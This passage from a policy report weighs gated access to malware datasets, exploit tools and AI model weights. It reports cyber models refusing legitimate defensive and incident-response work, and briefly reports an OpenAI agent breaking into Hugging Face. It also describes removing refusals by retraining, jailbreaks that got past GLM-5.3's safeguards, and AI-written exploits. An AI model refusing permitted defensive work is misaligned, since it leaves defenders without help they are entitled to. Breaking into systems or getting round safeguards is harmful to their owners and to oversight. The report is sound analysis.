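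Košťál and Jureček used MalwareTotal's code and four other programs to make 77,943 altered malware files, which they announced as a public download in May 2026. MalwareTotal made about a third of the files in one of the dataset's two parts (11,535 of 33,596). Košťál and Jureček also modified it to work against EMBER2024. They mention no restriction on publishing its output, and nothing suggests that they broke an agreement.

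Whether the gate failed depends on what it was for. The altered files got out, but the program that made them, which is more dangerous, did not. But the original malware is public, so anyone who matches an altered file to its original can see exactly what the program changed. With thousands of such pairs, a patient person could learn a lot about how the program works.

The makers of a gated tool should therefore decide in advance what recipients may do with its output. The conditions for BODMAS and Drebin restrict sharing the data, but they don't mention altered files made from it or models trained on it. A better agreement might let recipients publish scores, hashes and feature vectors freely but require them to ask before releasing working files. It shouldn't ban publication, because gated access is supposed to allow research like Košťál and Jureček's experiment with mislabeled training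 data.

### When somebody rebuilds the code

Restricting access to code also fails if an outsider can write equivalent code from a public description. This used to take a lot of skilled work. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) cites an earlier project in which 43 security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 known flaws in Linux, or about ten hours per flaw. The 2025 study introduced a system of AI agents that attempts to collect the public information about a flaw, set up the vulnerable software, write an exploit, and write a test to confirm that the exploit works.

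*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) describes a system in which one part plans the attack and another writes the code and runs increasingly strict tests on it. Given public descriptions and the vulnerable source code, it reproduced 82.9% of 387 flaws in JavaScript packages and 54.3% of 230 flaws in a more varied set. Human judges rated its exploits slightly higher than ones written by people.

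Agents do worse when they have less information. In *CyberBinGym* (November 2026), they received a program before and after a patch, but no description of the flaw. They found the flaw in most of the 100 tasks, but had much more difficulty using it to steal a secret from a running service. OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 20% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude in 6%, and Kimi, a Chinese model, in none.

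These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. *ExploitGym* (2026), a similar test, gave agents one attempt at each task, with limited time and money and no specialized tools. The agents still exploited some complex targets, including parts of operating system kernels. *ExploitGym* also notes that a less reliable agent can help a skilled attacker, who can finish a partly working exploit by hand.

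All of these tests involve flaws in particular pieces of software, so they don't directly show whether an agent could rebuild a research tool like MalwareTotal from its paper, which is a bigger programming job. But the agent could test each attempt against a detector, and this kind of quick feedback is what makes agents good at reproducing exploits. If a paper describes its method in full, it seems unwise to rely on restricting access to the code for more than a year or two.

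Gates around data should work better. An agent that reads Liu and colleagues' paper could write a new malicious skill, but it couldn't reproduce the 157 the researchers found, or the victims' details and server addresses that malware sometimes contains. Where such details are the main danger, a gate still protects information that a description doesn't include.

### Who gets left out

Recipient lists only partly support critics' claim that gated access favors well-known institutions in rich countries. By December 2023, AndroZoo had issued 2,158 keys to researchers in 86 countries. According to Alecci and colleagues, 511 went to China, 308 to the United States, 222 to India and 86 to the United Kingdom. BODMAS has recipients at Sana'a University in Yemen, a university in Zimbabwe and a women's engineering college in Ajmer, India. Drebin's list includes universities in Cameroon and Algeria.

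Researchers with university jobs can evidently get access from almost anywhere, although the lists don't show who applied unsuccessfully. The more formal Cambridge scheme reaches only 31 countries, perhaps because universities without a legal department have more trouble signing an agreement, or because fewer people want to study hacking forums than Android apps.

Gates plainly exclude people without an institution. AndroZoo doesn't process requests from personal email addresses. Its own 2024 retrospective has five authors, one of whom is an independent researcher and would apparently not qualify for a key under these conditions. Independent testers find and report many software flaws, so excluding them matters.

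Connections also help researchers get data. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026) analyzed 377 email requests to researchers, some of them for brain-imaging results, and found that recipients were more likely to answer someone they knew. A psychology professor told Pankow and colleagues that his PhD students had the Cambridge data almost from their first day because he already had approval. A student whose supervisor doesn't have approval may wait months for it.

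One remedy is an independent committee of people who didn't make the dataset, which would judge access requests by published criteria. It would keep working after the authors moved on, and it would remove a conflict of interest, since authors who handle their own requests can refuse a rival who wants to disprove their results. IMPACT, a data-sharing scheme for security research, already does something similar. Its central office processes requests for many providers' datasets under a common legal framework.

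A committee costs money, though, and the Cambridge centre's experience suggests that central handling doesn't guarantee quick answers. If the committee also requires an institutional email address, it will exclude the same people. It would be fairer if it let an established researcher vouch for an independent one and share responsibility for the files. It should also publish how many requests it refuses and why, which would show whether the critics are right. For people it still can't approve, it could run their code on the data and return the results.

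Authors can make access fairer without a committee by gating fewer files. Anyone can download the feature vectors in BODMAS without asking, and there is little reason to gate the hash list in *The MalRadar Dataset*.

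## When should model weights be withheld?

Outsiders can often rebuild a program from its description, but rebuilding a large trained model also means paying for the training again. Restricting access to weights can therefore work for longer than restricting access to code. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on what the model does. An attacker who has the weights of a malware detector can practice evading that detector in private, while one who has the weights of a model that finds software flaws and writes exploits can use it against any target.

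### What a detector's weights add

Attackers without the weights can still submit files to a detector and see which ones it flags. Košťál and Jureček call this the black-box setting. In the white-box setting, the attacker also has the weights and can use gradients. Black-box attacks work by trial and error, which is usually slower than using gradients.

Published results don't show a large advantage for white-box attacks, though. In a well-known 2018 attack, Kolosnjaji and colleagues used the weights of MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, to choose bytes to add to the end of malware. About 60% of the altered files evaded MalConv. Black-box programs have since done about as well or better. The table gives the rates that the makers of two such programs reported, as Košťál and Jureček summarize them.

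| Black-box program | Target | Share of files that got past |
|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | Open research detectors | 74–97% |
| MAB-Malware | Commercial antivirus products | 32–48% |
| AMG | EMBER, which it had trained against | 53.84% |
| AMG | MalConv | 11.41% |
| AMG | Commercial antivirus products | 2.31% on average |

The comparison with the 2018 attack is rough because the teams used different malware and the newer programs can make many more kinds of changes. White-box access also helps an attacker less against EMBER than against MalConv, because EMBER consists of decision trees, whose score changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient to follow.

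Having the weights mainly gives an attacker more privacy and speed. VirusTotal passes uploaded files on to antivirus companies, so an attacker who tests malware there exposes it to them. A company that runs its detector on its own servers can notice and block an account that sends hundreds of nearly identical files. Someone with the weights can secretly test as many files as they like and see the exact score each time instead of just a verdict.

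That practice mostly helps against the detector used in training. AMG's success rate fell from more than half to about 2% when its makers tested it on commercial products. In one test, an earlier program, Gym-malware, did worse than random changes. After training against a research detector, it cut the median number of antivirus products that flagged a file from 54 out of 65 to 26, while random changes cut it to 16.

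EMBER2024 and SOREL-20M could reasonably release their trained detectors, because other researchers need a fixed baseline to compare new detectors with and nobody relies on these models for protection. Both datasets also include labeled feature vectors, from which anyone could train a very similar detector, so withholding the weights would have achieved almost nothing. A commercial vendor has good reason to withhold its weights, because its detector protects paying customers, its training data is private, and both criminals and competitors would want a copy.

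### Is a secret detector safer?

Secrecy gives vendors of malware detectors limited protection, because many of them install the software on customers' computers, where others can examine it. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered a machine-learning antivirus product from Cylance and found that it was unusually likely to rate a particular video game as safe. When they added text from the game's program file to malware, the product classified most of a sample of 384 malicious files as safe.

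The researchers needed considerable skill to find this mistake, so secrecy had presumably kept less capable people from finding it. But secrecy had also kept friendly outsiders from finding it earlier.

Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key, which the owner can change. A detector has nothing quite like a key, because retraining it probably leaves many of its blind spots in place.

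I think vendors still have reason to keep their weights private, because doing so has little downside for the vendor and makes attackers work harder. But a vendor should test its detector on the assumption that attackers have a copy. If the detector fails badly in that test, secrecy will not protect it for long. Withholding the weights also prevents outsiders from inspecting the model, though contests like the US Navy's can still measure how well it works.

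### Why a capable model is different from a dataset

Nobody can recall model weights or a dataset after publication, but a malware collection gets less useful every month. A model that finds flaws also works on software its makers never saw, including programs written after its release. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model for a particular kind of attack and train away its built-in refusals.

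A company that hosts its model can monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. It loses these options when it releases the weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a host can also fix a fault for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can't make anyone install an update.

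Few people own hardware that can run the largest open models, so many rent access from hosting companies. Those companies could keep logs and refuse suspicious work, but the model's developer cannot make them do so.

Meta learned early how hard it is to restrict access to model weights. In February 2023, it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for noncommercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept spreading, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and no well-known disaster followed, but access restrictions that fail within a week would be useless for a model that could do serious harm.

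### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers have often judged the safety of an open model by how often it refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers can retrain a model after downloading it, so the model tested may not be the one they use. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers therefore retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

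The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. For the cybersecurity part, they removed the model's refusals and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that players solve by breaking into a deliberately flawed program. The model had a terminal with hacking tools and a web browser, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

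They then tested it on professional-level challenges that it hadn't trained on, and on five simulated networks. The results were unimpressive:

- On the professional challenges, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error.
- Every version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year.
- No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated attacks without hints.
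- Three other ways of improving performance added no more than four percentage points.

The original model never refused a task in these tests, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching source code in private, but an attacker making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

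OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed tests of a retrained gpt-oss-120b and concluded that it had not reached "High" risk in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI uses that label for models that would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. The company released the original weights and withheld the retrained ones.

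The comparison with existing models is the weakest part of the cybersecurity test. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open models and found that at least one of them usually scored about as well. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3. Attackers could already use o3, which refused 0.7% of the tasks, but OpenAI could monitor them and close their accounts. To estimate the marginal risk of releasing weights, they should have compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models, ideally after retraining those too.

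The simulated networks also provide very little evidence about whether one model is more dangerous than another, because every model scored zero on them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data included no real zero-day flaws, that their tools were basic, and that other researchers had got better results by having several agents share the work. OpenAI was also judging its own product, which it wanted to release.

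Even so, the conclusion was probably right for that model. A well-funded team with OpenAI's own training software had tried hard to make it better at hacking and had mostly failed. The method is more useful than the result, which is now well out of date. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a dangerous level of capability. A developer that considers only the marginal risk of each release would miss this.

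### How developers decided in 2026

Most teams that train security models work on a much smaller scale. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) used a single server with eight graphics processors to retrain two of Alibaba's open Qwen models on material about software flaws, attack techniques and defenses. The smaller model's average score on a set of security tests rose from 48.6 to 61.7, and the larger one's from 54.6 to 63.2.

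Ovadia and colleagues say they will test how people could misuse the models before deciding what to release. They may release "higher-risk artifacts" in stages or to approved users "when warranted". They also promise to document each model's intended uses and limits, and to release only the training data they have permission to share.

The plan is sensible, but it doesn't say what result would warrant a restriction. The published scores aren't enough to decide, because the tests mostly measure knowledge and analysis, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could carry out a long attack on their own. A team in this position could set a threshold in advance, such as releasing the weights unless the model beats the best open model at writing exploits.

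MiST would very likely pass. Its models are small, and anyone can download the Qwen models it started from. The paper also describes the training method in detail, so a gate would mainly stop people who lack the skill or the money to repeat it.

The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model during the delay. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which allows almost any use.

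Two weeks is enough time to test a model but not to protect the people it might be used against, since many of them take months to install a patch.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Weak safeguards matter for casual misuse, but stronger refusals would only briefly have delayed a determined attacker who had the weights, so the decision that mattered was whether to release the weights at all.

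When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and asked it to attack the current version. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. None of the companies that gave the researchers access to the model refused the work or stopped them.

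The $1,000 figure leaves out the preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, and about as much on Google's Chrome browser, which they didn't manage to break into.

### What researchers lose without the weights

Some research can't be done through an interface because it requires access to the weights. Ovadia and colleagues could not have built MiST without the Qwen weights. Outsiders can repeat OpenAI's worst-case test on gpt-oss, and could show that OpenAI didn't try hard enough, but they can't repeat it on a closed model. AISI also does some of its own safety research on open models for this reason.

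Releasing weights also makes results easier to reproduce, because a downloaded copy stays the same while a hosted model can change. An owner who won't release weights could at least keep dated versions of the model available for several years.

Withholding weights can also make it harder to analyze confidential code. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that an organization can use an open model to analyze private code that it can't send to an outside company. The model doesn't have to be the best available, since it can do simpler jobs such as drafting patches or filtering out false alarms.

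Withholding weights does hinder research, but most of that research doesn't require the newest model. For instance, someone studying how models represent malicious code can usually work with one that is a year old. The loss is greatest for research on the most capable systems, which are also the ones with the strongest case for withholding.

### How many months withholding buys

If a developer withholds a model, attackers have to wait until somebody releases an equally capable one. Several groups have estimated the length of this wait by finding which older closed model a new open one matches. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its estimate in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The most recent estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many security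 tests.

| Estimate | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Leading closed models on Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |

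AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed by its measurements. Barry's higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened again, because he used a different method.

The estimates also conflict somewhat with Anthropic's account. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so Mythos Preview was not yet public six or seven months before that release. The two models may have the same kind of skill without being equally good at it.

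The lag also depends on the task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 19 open models with seven closed ones on multi-step threat intelligence tasks. Once the researchers relaxed a limit on how long the models could work, the best open models matched the best closed ones, and one did so at a small fraction of the cost.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become open, could write exploits for 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it never gained full control of the target, while the leading US models, with their safeguards turned off, did so for 20 of the flaws. However, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

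A lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. All these estimates also show only how long open models took to match older closed ones. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the big improvements of April 2026 as quickly. The closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, although an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

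Withholding a model's weights meaningfully delays attackers only if the model is better than what they can already download. The delay might be four to seven months for the most capable model in the world, but it would be negligible for a model like MiST or gpt-oss.

Delaying the release of model weights by six months is worthwhile if defenders use the time. By Cyentia's figures, owners would fix roughly 50% to 70% of affected systems in that period if someone found the flaws and wrote the patches at the start. If the developer keeps the model to itself, the delay mostly postpones the problem.

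### Who has to wait

The lag between release dates differs from how long withholding delays an attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes that lag from the time a particular attacker needs to switch to another model, and from the time until an attack or a defense is in use. Some attackers will find a way to misuse a hosted model and not wait at all. Others will need months to turn an open model into a working operation, as the cost of preparing the Firefox attacks suggests.

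Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been released in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible change. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word.

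Neither the quiet month nor the bad one is conclusive, because attackers may need longer than a month to make use of a new model, and a rise in reported flaws could come from defenders searching harder. Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the page hosting it.

Withholding weights can also delay defenders. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff tried to use a commercial model to analyze the attack, but the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Opus. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

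Hugging Face was lucky that a good open model existed and that its staff knew how to run one. A hospital in the same position would probably have had neither the hardware nor the expertise. A developer that withholds its weights should therefore approve incident responders in advance, because applying for access during a break-in would delay their response.

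## What has restricted access to AI companies' cyber models achieved?

Anthropic and OpenAI both approve some defenders to use their strongest hacking models through hosted access. In the most detailed study so far, the firms in Anthropic's program published many more flaws in their own software, but attackers exploited about as many flaws in that software as before.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said similar abilities would soon spread, and it wanted to give defenders a "head start".

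Anthropic chose the members. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, again without naming them.

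Members use the model to protect the software they make, as well as open-source code. Anthropic is covering up to $100 million of that use with credits, and it donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. Its terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's Daybreak program takes applications from companies and individual security professionals. It includes an earlier scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the limited release of a specialized security model under that scheme in May.

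Hugging Face was not alone in having a commercial model refuse to help with defense. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates. In August, in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company announced two tiers:

- Daybreak Blue is for defensive work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists finding flaws, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches.
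- Daybreak Red also covers offensive work, such as simulating attacks and building tools to test a customer's defenses.

OpenAI judges applicants on their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen security for others. An administrator at the customer then turns on access for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app, users turn on reduced refusals for individual requests. This should give OpenAI a record of which work relied on the special access. OpenAI says customers may work only on systems and data they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Its usage policies and other safeguards still apply.

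*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model in the program. OpenAI trained it to be better at security work and to refuse less of it. In November, OpenAI released it first to a select group of Red customers, with the rest of the tier due to follow within weeks. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. An attacker would need an ordinary account on the machine to use the Linux exploits, but could then take complete control of it.

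OpenAI has taken a similar approach with its general-purpose model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said in September that Astra had reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. Google's Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber restrictions.

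Companies don't always decide alone who can use their models. In June 2026 the US government limited access to new ones. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

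### Comparing Glasswing firms with firms that had no access

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London evaluated Glasswing in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* He compared 13 members (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, the six months before the launch and the six months after it. He assigned each flaw to the firm whose product it affected, so a flaw that Google's researchers found in Apple's software counts for Apple.

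Mosk measured how much disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms and subtracted the growth at the Chinese firms. In simplified form, his equation is

log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access

Here N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm term accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having more software than most companies, and the month term accounts for changes that affected every firm. Access is 1 once a firm has Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth that came with access. Zero has no logarithm, so adding 1 to N keeps months with no published flaws from being dropped.

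The estimate for β was 0.784, which means that firms with access disclosed about 2.2 times (e^0.784) as many flaws as they would have without it, or about 36 more per firm each month. The table converts Mosk's main estimates into percentages, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from his standard errors.

| Outcome at Glasswing firms | Comparison group | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
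| Flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | +151% | +66% to +278% |
| Flaws disclosed, allowing for an earlier Claude model | Chinese firms | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| Flaws disclosed, through May only | 26 large non-Chinese firms | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Number of flaws exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | −34% | −68% to +38% |
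| Number of flaws with public exploit code within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | +65% | −2% to +178% |

These ranges may be too narrow because only 13 firms had access. For the first row, a method designed for small numbers of firms gives a range of about 40% to 240%, which still excludes zero. Mosk also repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, as one would expect if access caused the increase.

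The extra flaws included serious ones. The number of flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled, as did the number of complex flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The increase doesn't seem to come from firms clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

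Mosk found no sign that vendors took longer to fix flaws, but he could measure this only for flaws they had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws within a month, most of which they hadn't yet disclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, so many flaws may still be waiting for fixes.

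### What else could explain the increase

Besides Mythos Preview, Chinese firms also couldn't use the public models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which were improving too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and when Mosk allowed for it separately, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 119% to 63%. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all came out in the two months after Glasswing began. A comparison with Chinese firms can't separate the effects of these three models from those of Mythos Preview.

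The 26 large non-Chinese firms are a better comparison in this respect, because they could buy the same public models. Compared with them, the estimated effect was only 40%, and the range includes zero, although the effect is statistically significant under the method for small numbers of firms. The estimate may be too low, because it covers only two months after the launch, when the increase was smaller than it later became, and because some of the 26 may have been among the organizations that Anthropic didn't name.

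The credits for finding flaws also suggest that the rise had other causes. The average Glasswing firm's own team found about 4 published flaws a month before access and 32 afterward, which is the best evidence that Mythos Preview helped. But this increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Individual researchers with no listed employer account for another quarter. They presumably had no access to the model, though some were probably using public AI models.

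Anthropic also selected firms whose software many others depend on, rather than choosing members at random. A firm that joins a prominent security program may assign more people to security at the same time, and the estimates would then include the effect of those extra people.

Disclosures also rose sharply at some firms outside the named group. Oracle's monthly count of disclosed flaws rose from about 28 before the launch to 67 in April and May, and then to 719 from June to September. Oracle may have joined the group in the June expansion, or it may have used other tools.

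### Did attacks fall?

Mosk checked whether attackers had used the disclosed flaws against two catalogs of exploited flaws, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security company VulnCheck. He looked at whether the first evidence of an attack appeared within one, two or three months of a flaw's publication, and included only flaws that had been public for the whole period.

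The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.92 percentage points (95% range 0.07 to 1.77) relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%. Over three months, the fall was not statistically significant. Relative to large non-Chinese firms, the fall was statistically significant over three months but not over one.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. If attackers exploit 6 of 300 flaws, the share is 2%. If the firms then publish 300 more flaws that nobody exploits, the share falls to 1%, but attackers have still exploited 6. Something like this seems to have happened at the Glasswing firms. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of their newly published flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

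That count is too small to reveal a moderate rise or fall. The data on Chinese firms are weaker still, because security companies detect attacks on those firms' products much later, often after the three months. For the year around the launch, the catalogs show only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products that were attacked within three months, compared with 59 in Glasswing firms' products.

Finding flaws earlier may reduce attacks only later, because attackers had probably prepared most of the exploits they used in the summer of 2026 before the launch. The study doesn't measure whether customers installed the fixes. Public exploit code seems to have increased roughly in line with disclosures, which gives attackers more code to use against customers who are slow to install them.

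The chosen firms found and fixed more serious flaws, so early access for defenders probably worked in that sense. Mosk doesn't show that it prevented attacks, and he calls the fall in the share of flaws exploited "suggestive rather than established".

The study also can't show whether keeping Mythos Preview from everyone else helped. It compares firms that had the model with firms that didn't, and both groups faced attackers who didn't have it. Judging the restriction would require knowing what attackers would have done with a public release, and there wasn't one.

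### Who was left out

Critics say these programs favor large companies over the volunteers who maintain small open-source projects. Commercial products contain much of the volunteers' code, so a flaw in a small project can affect many companies. Glasswing members can search that code for flaws, but this may only give unpaid maintainers more reports to deal with.

Both companies have tried to help. Anthropic's $4 million in donations is a substantial sum for open-source groups, though small next to the $100 million in credits. OpenAI works with the security company Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes as an effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Paying for fixes as well as searches is more useful than paying for searches alone, because it reduces the maintainer's work.

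Other software may also have benefited indirectly. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They seem to have moved to software where they weren't competing with Mythos Preview, although part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

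Excluding Chinese firms also leaves people outside China somewhat less protected if they own those firms' routers or are attacked through them. Attackers take over large numbers of home routers from manufacturers such as Tenda and TOTOLINK and use them to attack other targets. Anthropic still has understandable reasons for refusing to give a powerful hacking model to companies under Beijing's control.

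### What happens after approval

Another criticism, which also applies to gated datasets, is that approving a customer does not control what the customer does later. An exploit is a file, so once the model has written one, the user can copy it to a computer that OpenAI can't monitor.

Because OpenAI hosts the model, it can examine requests and end access. But the rule that customers may test only authorized systems is hard to enforce when the work involves source code. Someone searching the Linux kernel for flaws sends much the same requests whether they want to fix the flaws or use them to attack somebody's server.

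The risk is greatest in the Red tier, whose customers have legitimate reasons to ask for working attacks. OpenAI could require them to name the system they are testing and provide the owner's permission before the model attacks it over a network. When customers develop exploits from source code, OpenAI could at least require them to report new flaws to the software's maintainers.

The number of exploited flaws at Glasswing firms didn't clearly rise in Mosk's figures, so there is no sign of widespread misuse in them. But a few careful attacks would not show up in these figures, particularly attacks on other companies' products.

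### Can outsiders check the companies' claims?

Scientists without access to a restricted model can't repeat the experiments its owner reports, but they can still check some of the results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a new method for signing digital messages. The other is a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

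In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why the attack on HAWK is much easier to check than the attack on AES. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. The AES attack shortens a very long calculation only somewhat, so nobody can run it to the end. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to make sure it proves the right statement.

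Outsiders could likewise check only part of OpenAI's Linux results without access to its models. Once the flaws are patched, OpenAI could publish the exploits, and anyone could test them on an old version of Linux. But OpenAI also says its researchers exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws with GPT-6 Cyber as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking that comparison requires access to both models, and knowing the instructions, computing budget and amount of human help in each study.

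Some outsiders do get access, including the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview and reported that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Mosk also cites an academic test in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of 898 real flaws and GPT-5.5 wrote them for 120.

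These tests are good evidence that the model is capable, but the company decides who may run them. Mosk's study avoids that problem because he used public records of flaws, which other researchers can reanalyze without asking Anthropic for anything. Anthropic could make such studies more accurate by publishing the full list of members and the dates they joined.

### Withholding findings about encryption

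In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding research findings as well as models (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, each company's researchers had been testing unreleased models when they independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The problem lies in the mathematics itself, so no software patch can remove it.

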